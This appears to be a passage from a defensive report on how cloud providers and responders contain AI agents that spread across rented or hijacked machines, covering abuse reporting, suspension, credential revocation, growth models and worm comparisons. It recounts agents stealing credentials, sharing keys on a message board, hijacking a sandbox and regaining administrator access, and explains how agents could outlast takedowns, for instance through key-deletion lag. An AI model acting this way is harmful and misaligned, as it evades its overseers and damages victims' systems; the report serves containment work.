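Suppose the first cloud company in the opening example works like AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, anyone can report abuse, customer or not. The retailer's analyst fills in a web form or sends an email with the times, the addresses and ports on both sides, and extracts from her logs. AWS has no interface for her security software to file reports automatically, so a company under attack from hundreds of addresses has to email a list.

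AWS staff review the report, work out which customer was using the address at the time, and email that customer. AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* explain that the email includes the analyst's report and sometimes her log extracts. AWS does not tell her who the customer is, and it does not promise to resolve the case by a particular date. The customer can fix the problem, dispute the report or, in exceptional cases, ask for more time. If the customer does not reply within 24 hours, AWS may block the machines or suspend the account.

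An agent that runs each container for nine minutes and takes a minute to start the next could use 144 containers in those 24 hours. If the agent or its operator opened the account, the email also shows the attacker which probes the victim noticed.

The AWS customer agreement (2026) allows AWS to suspend an account as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably decides that the activity endangers others or could be fraudulent. But AWS tries to disable only the specific resource involved. This protects a shop with a hacked website, but it doesn't stop an agent that has already deleted the reported container. To stop the agent, AWS would have to suspend the account or key the agent uses to order new containers.

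Google Cloud usually suspends a whole project, the unit in which a customer groups related machines and data, and shuts down everything running in it. According to its *Project suspension guidelines*, it can also suspend a billing account, which stops every project that the account pays for. Suspending the billing account is more useful against an agent with several projects. Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) allows the sandbox company to suspend customers who break its rules, which include a ban on cryptocurrency mining.

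| | AWS | Google Cloud | Modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual first step | Notice to the customer, often with 24 hours to reply | Notice to the customer, who must fix the problem promptly | Notice and a chance to fix the problem |
| Faster action | Suspension immediately on notice, for security risks or possible fraud | Suspension without warning in a security emergency | Suspension without warning in an emergency |
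| What stops | If possible, only the offending resource | The project and everything running in it | The customer's access to the service |
| What happens to data | Kept for 30 days after an ordinary closure, but with no such promise if AWS terminates for abuse | Marked for deletion after nine months' suspension and gone about 30 days later, with some storage deleted much sooner | Deleted promptly after processing; account deleted within 60 days of termination |

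The last row matters to investigators because evidence can disappear. A suspended Google project may keep its disks for months, but anything held only in memory is lost when Google shuts the machines down. At Modal, the customer's data may be gone before anyone complains. A victim's first report should therefore ask the provider to preserve evidence, before the provider has decided whether there was abuse.

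### Whose account is it?

Google Cloud tells customers that cryptocurrency mining in a project usually follows a compromise, such as a leaked credential, though the account holder may also be a criminal. In *Appeal* (2026), an independent developer described accidentally exposing a key on a website for a few hours. Thieves used it to run up about $1,924 in charges overnight, when the normal bill was at most $5 a day, and Google suspended the project.

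Other customers are merely careless. A company testing an appointment chatbot wrote in *Project suspended for "Abuse Policy Violation" due to n8n testing loop* that it had lost access to its project because a faulty loop sent a burst of requests. To the provider, a runaway loop may look much like an agent working at machine speed.

Suspension can also prevent an innocent customer from fixing the problem. Tanveer116004 (2026) complained that after Google suspended their company's project for apparent hijacking, the team could no longer read its logs or replace its keys. Tanveer116004 also believed the alarm was false. These reports come from the customers and don't include Google's side. AWS lets suspended customers ask to regain access so they can fix the problem.

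A reseller, or a company that runs code for its own users, may have thousands of people's work on one account, so suspending the account would cut off all of them for what one did. AWS holds these customers responsible for their users and requires them to cut off an offender as soon as they learn of a violation. Google tells them to set up their own channel for abuse reports. A report may therefore have to pass through two companies before it reaches anyone who can identify the agent's account. If each company allows 24 hours for a reply, that could take two days.

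AWS's agreement makes customers responsible for everything done through their accounts, even by intruders, but the right response still depends on who is using the account. If a thief is using a stolen key, the customer can replace the key and keep the rest of the account running. If the attacker opened the account, the provider should close it and look for others like it. The account's age, its payment history and any sudden change in its use can help the provider tell the two cases apart. Google also asks customers who appeal whether the behaviour was intentional and whether somebody had compromised the project, but a criminal can give the same answers as a victim.

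### Modal's customer in July 2026

The Modal customer whose environment OpenAI's agents hijacked was both careless and a victim. The customer had put an application online that ran code submitted by anyone on the internet, without requiring a login. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the attacker's code stayed inside that customer's container and affected no other customer's work. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Hugging Face later corrected its report to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal.

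OpenAI found that the agents used a single container to query other companies' services with leaked credentials and to forward requests through short-lived tunnels. They also used stolen credentials to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network, which let them bypass some of the protections around the company's source code.

Modal would have had trouble recognising any of this as abuse. An application that runs strangers' code is supposed to run unfamiliar programs, and some of them will legitimately contact other sites. Modal's terms forbid customers from giving outsiders direct use of its service, but it is unclear whether that covers an application like this one. Modal does not expose sandboxes to the public by default, but customers can. It recommends that customers require a login and restrict outgoing connections.

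A provider could make the second recommendation compulsory for any sandbox that strangers can use. The agents needed this container mainly to reach other systems, so a short list of permitted destinations would have made it nearly useless to them. The rule would burden customers whose applications need to reach the whole internet.

Notifying the customer makes sense in a case like this, because the customer could close the opening and had no reason to protect the agents. Deleting the environment immediately would have been a mistake, since Hugging Face later recovered some of the agents' logs from it.

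### How quickly do hosts respond?

Most research on response times measures how long a malicious website stays online after somebody reports it. The security project abuse.ch runs URLhaus, a list of sites that distribute malware, and notifies the companies that host them. Over two months it notified more than 600 hosts, of which 16% reacted within six hours on average and 2% within one hour (abuse.ch, 2018). Security Affairs later reported that malware sites on URLhaus stayed online for an average of 8 days and 10 hours. The three largest malware-hosting networks in China took more than a month to react (abuse.ch, 2019).

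*ReDence* (2026) describes an automated detector that found 4,042 scam sites in October 2026. The researchers immediately reported each site to its hosting provider. At first 17.7% of the sites were offline, and a week later 41.3% were. The researchers cannot say how much of the increase their reports caused, because some sites would have disappeared anyway.

Providers seem to act faster when they can recognise the abuse at a glance. Within a week, 80.5% of the sites impersonating banks were offline, compared with only 30.9% of the online-shopping scams. An agent's probes are harder to judge than either kind of site, because the provider has to interpret another company's logs.

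Domain registrars can be much faster. In *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 phishing domains and found that they lasted an average of 70 minutes after appearing on a blocklist. Domains they did not report lasted 61 minutes, so the reports did not visibly speed up takedowns. Registrars may already have been following the blocklists or receiving reports from other people.

All these periods start late. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains appeared on a blocklist a median of 42.4 days after they were registered. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) found that malicious PDFs in cloud storage stayed online for an average of six months. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) studied criminals who took over web addresses that still pointed to abandoned cloud resources. More than a third of these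 hijackings lasted over 65 days before the owner corrected the address.

Part of the reason is money. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) draws on interviews with 24 hosting and web-development companies about warnings that customers' sites were vulnerable. Many considered customers responsible for their own applications. Low fees and the number of sites compromised every day also discouraged them from doing more. Reports of an attack in progress are more urgent than these warnings, but a host that earns a few dollars a month from a customer still can't afford to investigate much.

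For disposable machines, the time until a particular address goes offline is nearly meaningless, because the agent deletes its own containers. A better measure, which none of these studies used, would be how long the account can keep ordering machines after the first credible report.

### PurpleUrchin

The people behind PurpleUrchin have already run a large operation on disposable cloud accounts, using free and trial accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the cloud companies' expense. Sysdig exposed the scheme in October 2022, after its tools flagged a suspicious container image that the operators had published. Its researchers found about 2,000 accounts at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, two services that run customers' code, as well as accounts at GitHub. They estimated that mining one Monero coin this way, then worth roughly $150, would cost providers more than $100,000 in computing.

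In January 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the operation was far larger. It examined 250 gigabytes of the operators' container data and found more than 130,000 accounts at companies including Heroku, GitHub and Togglebox. Unit 42 called the group Automated Libra and believed it was based in South Africa. At its peak in November 2022, the group's software opened three to five GitHub accounts every minute, using simple image-processing tools to get past the CAPTCHAs. The group left bills unpaid on some accounts at other companies, which suggested that it had signed up with stolen or fake cards.

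Reviewing 130,000 accounts individually, at five minutes each, would take one analyst more than five years of full-time work. Providers therefore had to find what the accounts had in common or make new ones harder to get.

Some providers had already begun restricting free computing before Sysdig's report. In 2021, GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, began requiring new users to provide a payment card before they could use its free computing. In August 2022, Heroku announced that it would end its free plans that November, citing the effort it put into dealing with fraud and abuse. The change removed an easy source of computing for criminals, but also for students and hobbyists.

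An agent could be harder to spot than PurpleUrchin. Mining keeps a processor busy for hours, which providers can measure, but a scaffold that sends a few commands and waits for a hosted model to reply needs very little computing. The agent could also run on a handful of accounts and would not have to open them fast enough to attract attention.

### What the law allows and requires

Providers get most of their power from their own contracts. Customers must accept the terms before ordering a machine, so a provider that finds a violation can suspend the account without a court order.

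In Europe, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including cloud companies, to accept electronic reports of illegal content from anyone and to decide on them in a timely, careful and objective way. Article 17 requires them to give affected customers reasons for any restriction. The Act sets no general deadline in hours. It is designed for content, so it fits a phishing page better than a container that attacks somebody else's server and leaves no content to remove.

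The Act also requires companies to publish how long they take to respond. But *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) points out that social networks' published response times are counted from the notification. A company could therefore report a short median time even if most abuse on its systems went unnoticed for weeks.

In the United States, section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code allows a government agency to make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order or other legal authority. The agency can renew the request for another 90 days. The provider does not have to create new records, so the request is useless if the provider never kept the relevant logs. Private victims cannot make these requests, so the retailer would have to involve the police or hope that the provider agreed to keep the records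 voluntarily.

Getting records from another country takes longer. Police traditionally ask their own government to ask the other government, which often takes many months. AWS keeps its standard control-plane history for 90 days, so the evidence may expire before the request arrives unless somebody has already asked AWS to preserve it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows agreements that let foreign authorities send orders directly to American companies, and the United States has made them with the United Kingdom and Australia. An EU regulation adopted in 2023, which applies from 18 August 2026, gives providers ten days to answer an order from another member state, or eight hours in an emergency. An answer within eight hours would help investigators, but the agent could replace its containers dozens of times in that period.

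Legal orders can also alert the suspect. AWS promises to tell customers when a government demands their data, unless the law or the order forbids it.

The United States has considered making cloud companies check who their foreign customers are. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such rules in January 2021, and the department published a proposal in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to verify the customer's identity. The proposal also covered foreign customers who train powerful AI models. The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025. That month President Trump revoked a separate 2023 order that was part of the proposal's basis.

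### Stricter checks or faster suspension?

The best evidence for stricter checks comes from domain registrars. *INFERMAL* compared 14,474 malicious domains across 31 registrars. Strict registration requirements were associated with 63% fewer malicious domains, and checking a customer's email address or phone number before purchase was associated with 70% fewer. Registrars that let software open accounts or buy domains had about five times as many. How quickly a registrar removed malicious domains had almost no effect on whether attackers chose it.

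This suggests that providers can achieve more by controlling who gets an account than by closing accounts faster. But the study shows only where criminals chose to register domains. Many may have gone to another registrar to avoid the checks, so we can't tell how much crime the checks prevented. When the researchers compared malicious registrations with legitimate ones, strict requirements reduced the odds that a domain was malicious by only about 19%. They expect that criminals would use stolen identities or hijack legitimate websites if every registrar adopted such checks.

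OpenAI's agents also did not have to pass a sign-up check, because they reached Modal through a customer's open application. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, which makes stolen ones more valuable.

Checks also burden honest customers. Collecting identity documents from everyone attracts thieves and excludes people who lack documents or need anonymity, such as journalists working under hostile governments. It seems better to match the check to the risk. A provider could require little more than a working email address and payment card to rent a few small machines, but ask new customers for proof of identity before renting them GPUs or hundreds of machines. An agent that needs one small container would still get through, but it could not easily run its own large model or expand quickly.

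When a provider suspends accounts quickly, the harm to customers suspended by mistake depends heavily on how soon it reinstates them. Google has told customers to expect an answer to an appeal within two business days. But Khaled_m (2025) reported waiting more than eight in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, and ErikaB (2026), a community manager at Google, acknowledged in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* that appeals sometimes take up to three weeks.

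In the earlier example of a cloud provider with 10 million launches a day, analysts checked about 20 suspicious accounts daily, and 15 of them were innocent. Suppose the provider suspended all 20 automatically, and the innocent accounts were different each day. If appeals took three weeks, about 315 innocent customers would be offline at any time, compared with about 30 if the provider answered within two days. Hiring more people to handle appeals would let a provider suspend accounts sooner without doing more harm to innocent customers. The provider could also start with a milder step, such as blocking an account's outgoing connections for an hour while an analyst investigates.

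Strict providers may also drive abusive customers to lax ones. The Internet Society reports that malicious domains rely on many cloud companies, with no single point of control. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus once complained that even Amazon and Google left botnet control servers online for weeks despite repeated reports, and suspected that weak customer verification was to blame.

Moving to a lax host has disadvantages for the attacker, though. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found large numbers of attack domains on the networks of major companies such as Cloudflare and AWS, and suggested that criminals prefer reputable networks because defenders are less likely to block them. An agent forced onto a little-known host would lose that protection. It might also struggle to find GPUs there, although an agent that uses a hosted model doesn't need any.

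## In what order, and how fast, must responders act?

An agent that loses a container can start another, and it may have spare keys. Responders therefore need to shut down its containers and revoke its keys in an order that it can't easily undo, and faster than it can replace them.

### A containment sequence

Nelson and colleagues leave out most technical details of containment because these change too often for one document to stay current. Cloud companies' guidance provides some of them. AWS's *Containment* describes measures that block traffic from a source, remove access, or block traffic to a target. Blocking a source does little against an agent whose address changes every ten minutes, so removing its access matters more.

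For an organisation that finds an agent working in its cloud account, this order makes sense:

| Step | What responders do | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Save logs, disks and any notes the agent left | Every later step destroys some evidence |
| 2. Stop new instances | Remove permission to create machines, or set a very low limit | Otherwise the agent replaces whatever they delete |
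| 3. Revoke credentials and live sessions | Disable stolen keys and end the sessions they opened | The agent could use them to reverse the other steps |
| 4. Restrict outgoing traffic | Allow running machines to contact only a short list of sites | A running program can attack others or send out data without the organisation's credentials |
| 5. Cut the coordination channel | Copy it, then close it | Surviving copies could use it to share new credentials |
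| 6. Stop inference | Ask the model's provider to refuse the agent's requests | The agent can't make new decisions without it, but another company usually has to act |
| 7. Remove footholds | Delete the agent's programs, accounts and keys | Responders need to know where they all are |

A large team can work on several steps at once. The order matters most where skipping a step would let the agent undo the work. For example, if responders delete the agent's containers while it can still create more, it can replace them.

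Preserving evidence should take minutes. AWS's *Eradication* advises customers to copy a machine's disk before deleting the machine if they need it for an investigation. One responder can export the older logs while the others move on to the next step.

Blocking new instances from launching is an attractive early step because it barely disrupts normal business. Machines already running keep running, so an online shop would lose only the ability to add more for the lunchtime rush.

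AWS's *Source containment* notes that changing a virtual machine's firewall group blocks future traffic but doesn't close connections that AWS is already tracking. A program already connected to a control server could keep using that connection, so responders also have to break it or stop the machine.

Responders close the coordination channel after revoking the credentials they know about, because the channel may contain others they have missed. OpenAI's agents posted stolen keys on their message board, so a responder who closed the board without copying it would have lost a list of keys to revoke.

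Stopping inference comes sixth only because the organisation under attack usually can't do it alone, so it should contact the model's provider at the start. Once the provider knows which requests to refuse, it should save its records and then refuse them immediately. Even then, programs the agent has already started will keep running. According to OpenAI, the agents' control program on Hugging Face's servers checked for new commands every five seconds. Such a program is idle without an agent to command it, but anyone who can post commands can still use it to get into the servers.

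### When deleting a key is not enough

In many cloud services, a program presents its long-lived key once and receives a session token, which it uses for every request until the token expires. The service may check only that the token is genuine and unexpired, not whether the key still exists. If the owner deletes a stolen key at 15:00, the thief can't get new tokens, but a token issued at 14:55 may still work for hours.

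AWS warns that anyone who obtains a long-lived key can use it to create temporary credentials, which the owner has to invalidate separately. An AWS role is a set of permissions that people and programs can borrow for a session. Sessions last one hour by default, but customers can extend them to 12 hours. In 12 hours, an agent that changed containers every ten minutes could go through 72 of them.

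The owner can disable a session before it expires by removing its permissions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks permissions at every request, so a session with no permissions is useless even though it is still valid. The change may take a few minutes to work.

AWS can also cut off all of a role's current sessions with one command. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this denies access to anyone who borrowed the role before the command or within about 30 seconds after it. Legitimate users also lose their sessions, and perhaps unsaved work. Sessions that start later are unaffected, so an agent that can still borrow the role can start another. The owner should therefore close the agent's route to the role before revoking the sessions.

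Google Cloud can't revoke the tokens of a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. These tokens last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has allowed it. To block a stolen token before it expires, the customer can disable the account or apply a policy that denies it access, but either may also interrupt legitimate programs that use the account. Google Cloud tells customers to wait at least 60 minutes before re-enabling a disabled account, or longer if they have extended its tokens. If a customer re-enables the account too early, the stolen token could work again.

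Microsoft's access tokens also last an hour by default. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) explains that an administrator can revoke a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens, but not an access token itself. Some Microsoft services can now end access sooner because they receive a notice when, for example, an administrator disables an account. Microsoft says they can act on it in near real time. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 post about extending instant revocation to the identities that programs use. The extension is especially useful against agents, which often use a program's credentials.

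A deleted key may keep working for a while because the deletion takes time to reach all of a provider's servers. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials in which the security company Aikido deleted a Google key, then sent three to five requests a second until none succeeded. The median key worked for about 16 minutes after deletion, and the longest-lasting for almost 23. Keys of this type can give access to Gemini, Google's AI model, so an agent that runs on Gemini could keep using the model for that long after its owner or victim deleted the key.

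Google first declined to change this, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Service account keys stopped working in about five seconds in the same tests, so Google can revoke credentials faster. Leon advises responders to allow 30 minutes for a deleted Google key to stop working and to watch for its use until then.

Leon cites research in which AWS keys kept working for about four seconds after deletion, long enough to create new credentials. Responders should therefore check for new keys and accounts after revoking the old ones, as well as before.

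### Why the clean-up has to be complete

On 19 July 2026, agents running a different OpenAI model used key material left by earlier activity to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package store. Hugging Face had locked the original agents out of its own systems six days before, but that didn't remove what they had left at OpenAI. The new agents could use the key material without being copies of the original agents or having any contact with them.

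Eradication therefore covers everything a later agent could use, including material that looks inactive. Nelson and colleagues advise looking for signs of an intrusion on other potential targets as well as on the machines responders already know about. A superficial search can let the incident continue elsewhere unnoticed. AWS tells responders to repeat the search whenever they find another affected machine, because that machine may lead to accounts or keys they had no reason to suspect.

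Replacing secrets can take longer than removing the agent. The agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets on 19 July. If one person spent five minutes replacing each secret and updating the programs that use it, the job would take about 80 hours. An organisation that has automated this work can finish before anyone uses most of the stolen secrets.

When responders can't be confident of finding every foothold, rebuilding a system is safer than cleaning it. OpenAI began a full rebuild of the cluster its agents had taken over. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation may have to replace hardware after an attack by a very sophisticated intruder whose methods it doesn't fully understand.

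Disposable machines make rebuilding easier, since an organisation can replace all its containers in minutes from a stored template. But if the agent has added a foothold to the template, every new container will include it.

### How fast is fast enough?

A simple model gives a rough idea of the speed that defenders need. Suppose each copy of an agent makes *b* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate *d*, so that a copy survives for 1/*d* days on average. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the expected number after *t* days is:

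N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

A removal here means that a copy can no longer continue. Deleting a container doesn't count if the agent's scaffold simply orders another.

Suppose each copy makes a new one every two days on average, so *b* = 0.5. If defenders remove a copy after one day on average, *d* = 1 and the population halves every 1.4 days. If they take four days, *d* = 0.25 and it doubles every 2.8 days. The population holds steady if they take two days, the same time a copy needs to make another.

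Now suppose that defenders who take four days find a credential that 95% of the copies need, and revoke it. One copy in 20 survives. If nothing else changes, the population returns to its old size in:

ln(20) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 12 days

The cut helps much more if defenders use those 12 days to speed up their other work. If they reduce the average removal time to one day, the number of surviving copies will shrink instead of recovering.

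When few copies remain, luck becomes important. Let *q* be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). After copying there are two copies, and both lines must die out:

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

When *b* is greater than *d*, the chance that a single copy's line dies out is *q* = *d*/*b*. (Otherwise, the line always dies out eventually.) For *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.25, a single surviving copy's line has a 50% chance of dying out if the defence doesn't improve further. The lines of five independent copies have only a 3% chance of all dying out, because 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. So if defenders cut 100 copies down to five and then relax, the agent will almost certainly return.

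Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice:

- The rates don't stay constant. An agent that is running out of money, accounts or GPUs will copy itself more slowly. Defenders may also slow down, because they tend to find the most conspicuous copies first.
- Copies aren't independent. One revoked credential can stop many at once, which makes extinction more likely than the formula suggests. But copies with a shared message board can also all learn from the one that finds a way around the defence.
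- The agent may change its methods after a takedown, so the survivors may be harder to remove than the original copies were.
- Extinction may not be permanent. A criminal can start the agent again, and another agent may find its notes.

Nobody has measured *b* for an agent spreading across the internet. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy, which would mean 24 to 48 copies a day if they always had another easy target. Defenders would then have to remove each copy in less than an hour. The real rate would probably be far lower, at least for agents that need GPUs. Because *b* is unknown, the model is more useful for comparing responses than for forecasting an outbreak.

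### Act at once or map first?

Defenders who cut one channel immediately may alert the agent while it still has several others. The botnet takedowns that lasted usually came after long preparation. But the agent can do more damage and make more copies while defenders map its accounts and channels.

Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to balance the need to recover quickly against the benefit of watching the attacker, but give no general rule for the order or speed of a response. Some organisations redirect an attacker into a sandbox to gather evidence, but they should consult their lawyers first. Nelson and colleagues warn that deliberate delay can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems.

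The growth model helps to show how much delay is tolerable. Suppose that defenders could remove half of the copies now, or 95% of them after mapping the rest of the network. Waiting leaves one-tenth as many survivors for each copy that exists at the time, so it produces fewer survivors unless the population grows more than tenfold in the meantime. At a doubling time of 2.8 days, defenders have:

ln(10) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 9.2 days

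If the population doubled every hour, they would have about 3.3 hours.

This counts only copies, and the damage may matter more. The agents in Hugging Face's systems went from running one command to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours. Observing them for nine days would have been a terrible idea, even if very few copies remained at the end.

Acting at once is usually better when the agent is stealing data, gaining privileges or copying itself quickly. It is also better when one company can stop the inference for every copy, because it doesn't need to find the machines first. On 19 July, OpenAI could have paused its tests before it understood what the agents had done, and studied the saved records afterwards.

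Mapping the operation before shutting any of it down makes more sense when a defender can reach only a small part of it and the agent is doing little harm. A cloud company that finds one account renting machines for an agent might spend an hour looking for other accounts with the same payment card or startup script, then suspend them all together. It should set a deadline for the suspension in advance, because investigators can always find a reason to keep watching.

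Defenders can often block new instances and the most harmful outgoing traffic while they investigate. The agent may mistake these blocks for an ordinary fault, as one of OpenAI's agents did when Hugging Face locked it out.

### What worms show about speed

Real worm outbreaks offer a check on the growth model. Code Red v2 began to spread on 19 July 2001 through a known weakness in Microsoft's web server software. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, with a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. Most owners took 16 days to fix the weakness, and thousands still had not fixed it after six weeks.

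Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated how well various defences would have contained such a worm. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second, and 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. An infected machine therefore needed about 20 minutes to find its first victim:

4,294,967,296 ÷ (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,193 seconds

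According to the growth model, defenders had to isolate each infected machine within 20 minutes on average. The simulation gave the same threshold. When every other machine on the internet began ignoring an infected machine within 20 minutes, the worm reached less than 1% of its potential victims in a day, but it spread widely when the delay was slightly longer.

The simple model breaks down later in an outbreak, when the worm begins to run out of victims. Moore and colleagues use an equation from epidemiology that allows for this:

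di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β is the rate at which each infected machine would find victims if no others were infected yet. Growth is nearly exponential while *i* is small, because 1 − *i* is close to 1, and it slows to a stop as *i* approaches 1.

Early luck also made a large difference. In 100 simulations, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average after four hours without any defence, but about 80% at the 95th percentile. Moore and colleagues therefore argue against designing a defence for the average outbreak, because such a defence would regularly fail.

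Defenders had much more time when they could recognise the worm's traffic instead of listing infected machines. One description of the traffic was enough to block every copy, so responding within two hours worked as well as isolating each infected machine within 20 minutes. Blocking a credential that every copy of an agent uses has the same advantage. But Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that kept changing its code might need a separate description for every copy, which would remove the advantage. Agents can easily rewrite their programs, so defenders should look for something harder to change, such as the account that pays for inference.

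Faster worms left defenders less time. If a worm probed 100 addresses a second, defenders had to recognise and block its traffic within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10%, or isolate each infected machine within three minutes. At 1,000 addresses a second, they had about two minutes to block the traffic.

All these results assume that every machine takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues also tested more realistic arrangements in which only some networks blocked the worm, two hours after it appeared. The worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day when three-quarters of networks filtered traffic at their customers' edge, but less than 5% when the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that passed through them.

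The companies that serve leading models or rent out GPUs may be similarly central to stopping agents. A few of them acting together could achieve more than thousands of potential victims acting separately.

A fast worm can spread through even small gaps in coverage. The 100 largest networks together covered 99.7% of the routes between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm that tried 100 addresses a second still infected 18% of its potential victims when those networks reacted in less than a second. A cloud or model company that refuses to cooperate could leave a similar gap for an agent, though the agent would also need an account there.

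In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, before people could respond effectively. Slammer fit in a single network packet. An agent that has to move more than 100 gigabytes of model weights can't spread that fast, and even an agent that copies only its scaffold needs an account or a break-in for each new machine.

Moore and colleagues also discuss a proposal to limit how often each machine can contact new ones. Applied everywhere, the limit could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but growth would still be exponential. A similar limit on new instances would be more effective when combined with removals. In the earlier example, cutting *b* from 0.5 to 0.05 would make the population shrink instead of grow, even if defenders still took four days to remove each copy.

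### Automatic responses and false alarms

Moore and colleagues concluded that defenders must contain a worm automatically, because people can't reliably react within minutes. They measure reaction time from detection until the block takes effect. For an agent, suppose the alarm takes one minute, a person takes 30 minutes to decide, and a Google key keeps working for 16 minutes after it is deleted. The total is 47 minutes, about as long as Palisade's agents took to make a copy.

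Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software take some containment steps automatically, such as stopping an infected container. They also suggest authorising internet and cloud providers in advance to act against certain attacks on a customer's behalf. Such an agreement could save hours when an attack begins at night. People should still be able to choose and carry out measures themselves.

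The danger is that an automatic system also acts on false alarms. In the earlier example of a large cloud provider, analysts checked about 20 suspicious accounts a day, and only five belonged to the agent. Suppose that the provider automatically stopped all 20 from creating instances for an hour. This would be worthwhile if the harm it prevented at each of the agent's accounts was more than three times the cost to each innocent customer:

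5 × harm prevented > 15 × cost to an innocent customer

An hour without new machines does most customers little harm, so it is much easier to justify than permanently deleting 20 customers' data. This suggests automating measures that are quick to reverse, such as limits on new machines or a short block on outgoing traffic, and leaving deletion and account closure to people. Ending sessions falls somewhere in between, because users can log in again but may lose unsaved work.

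Some emergency measures are so disruptive that staff should prepare them in advance and start them by hand. If customers might need to end every employee's command-line session at once, Google Cloud advises them to write a script beforehand and test it on a few users. A script that fails halfway through a real attack could leave the agent connected and the responders locked out.

An attacker may also deliberately trigger automatic measures to shut down a victim's legitimate services. Capping how many machines the system can block without a person's approval would reduce this risk, but would also limit the response to a fast attack.

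Since July, OpenAI has chosen to combine human judgement with automatic action for its own agents. Its monitoring system checks models' written reasoning and pages staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a system that would end a test if nobody answers an alert promptly.

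If the same rule had applied to the security alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would also have changed the response to the port sweep in June, when staff let the test continue. Under the new rule, staff must pause when they are uncertain, and they have even less reason to continue after a confirmed alert like the one in June.

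The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless research. OpenAI can accept that more easily than a cloud company can, because it can restart its own tests. A cloud company that paused every customer it could not clear within 30 minutes would cut off hospitals and shops as well as agents.

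## What if no one can switch the agent off?

In cases (b) and (c), the agent runs its own model on rented or hijacked machines, so no company can end its inference by refusing its requests. Defenders have to find the machines or cut off the money and connections that keep them running. Sourbut still considers full escape hypothetical, so the evidence comes from hardware requirements, laboratory tests and planning exercises.

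### Weights that nobody can take back

Model weights are ordinary files, so everyone who downloads published weights gets a complete copy that works without further contact with the developer. The developer can take down its download page, and a site such as Hugging Face can remove copies it hosts, but neither can delete copies on other people's disks. Releasing a safer version doesn't change those copies either. A licence may forbid misuse, but a court can enforce it only against someone it can identify.

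Leaked weights can spread in the same way. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. If a thief keeps stolen weights private, police might recover every copy by finding the servers quickly, though they would struggle to prove that no other copies existed.

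Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest models that anyone can now download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions, it ranks first among openly published models but 13th overall, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026).

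The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which stores each parameter in about four bits. The weights therefore take up:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as suitable hardware. Such a server has eight GPUs with more than 2 terabytes of memory in total, so one server can hold the model. With older H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes each, an operator would need at least 18. Consumer graphics cards have far too little memory.

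GPUs are not strictly necessary, though. The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token, or fragment of a word, so it must read about 52 gigabytes of weights per token. An ordinary server with enough memory, reading 500 gigabytes a second, could produce at most about ten tokens a second. An agent could still work on such a server, but slowly, while a GPU server could run many agents at once.

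An agent can also choose a smaller model. Palisade's chain of copies used Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one data-centre GPU.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considers whether agents outside anyone's control could support themselves and multiply. It covers the path from their first income to a large population.

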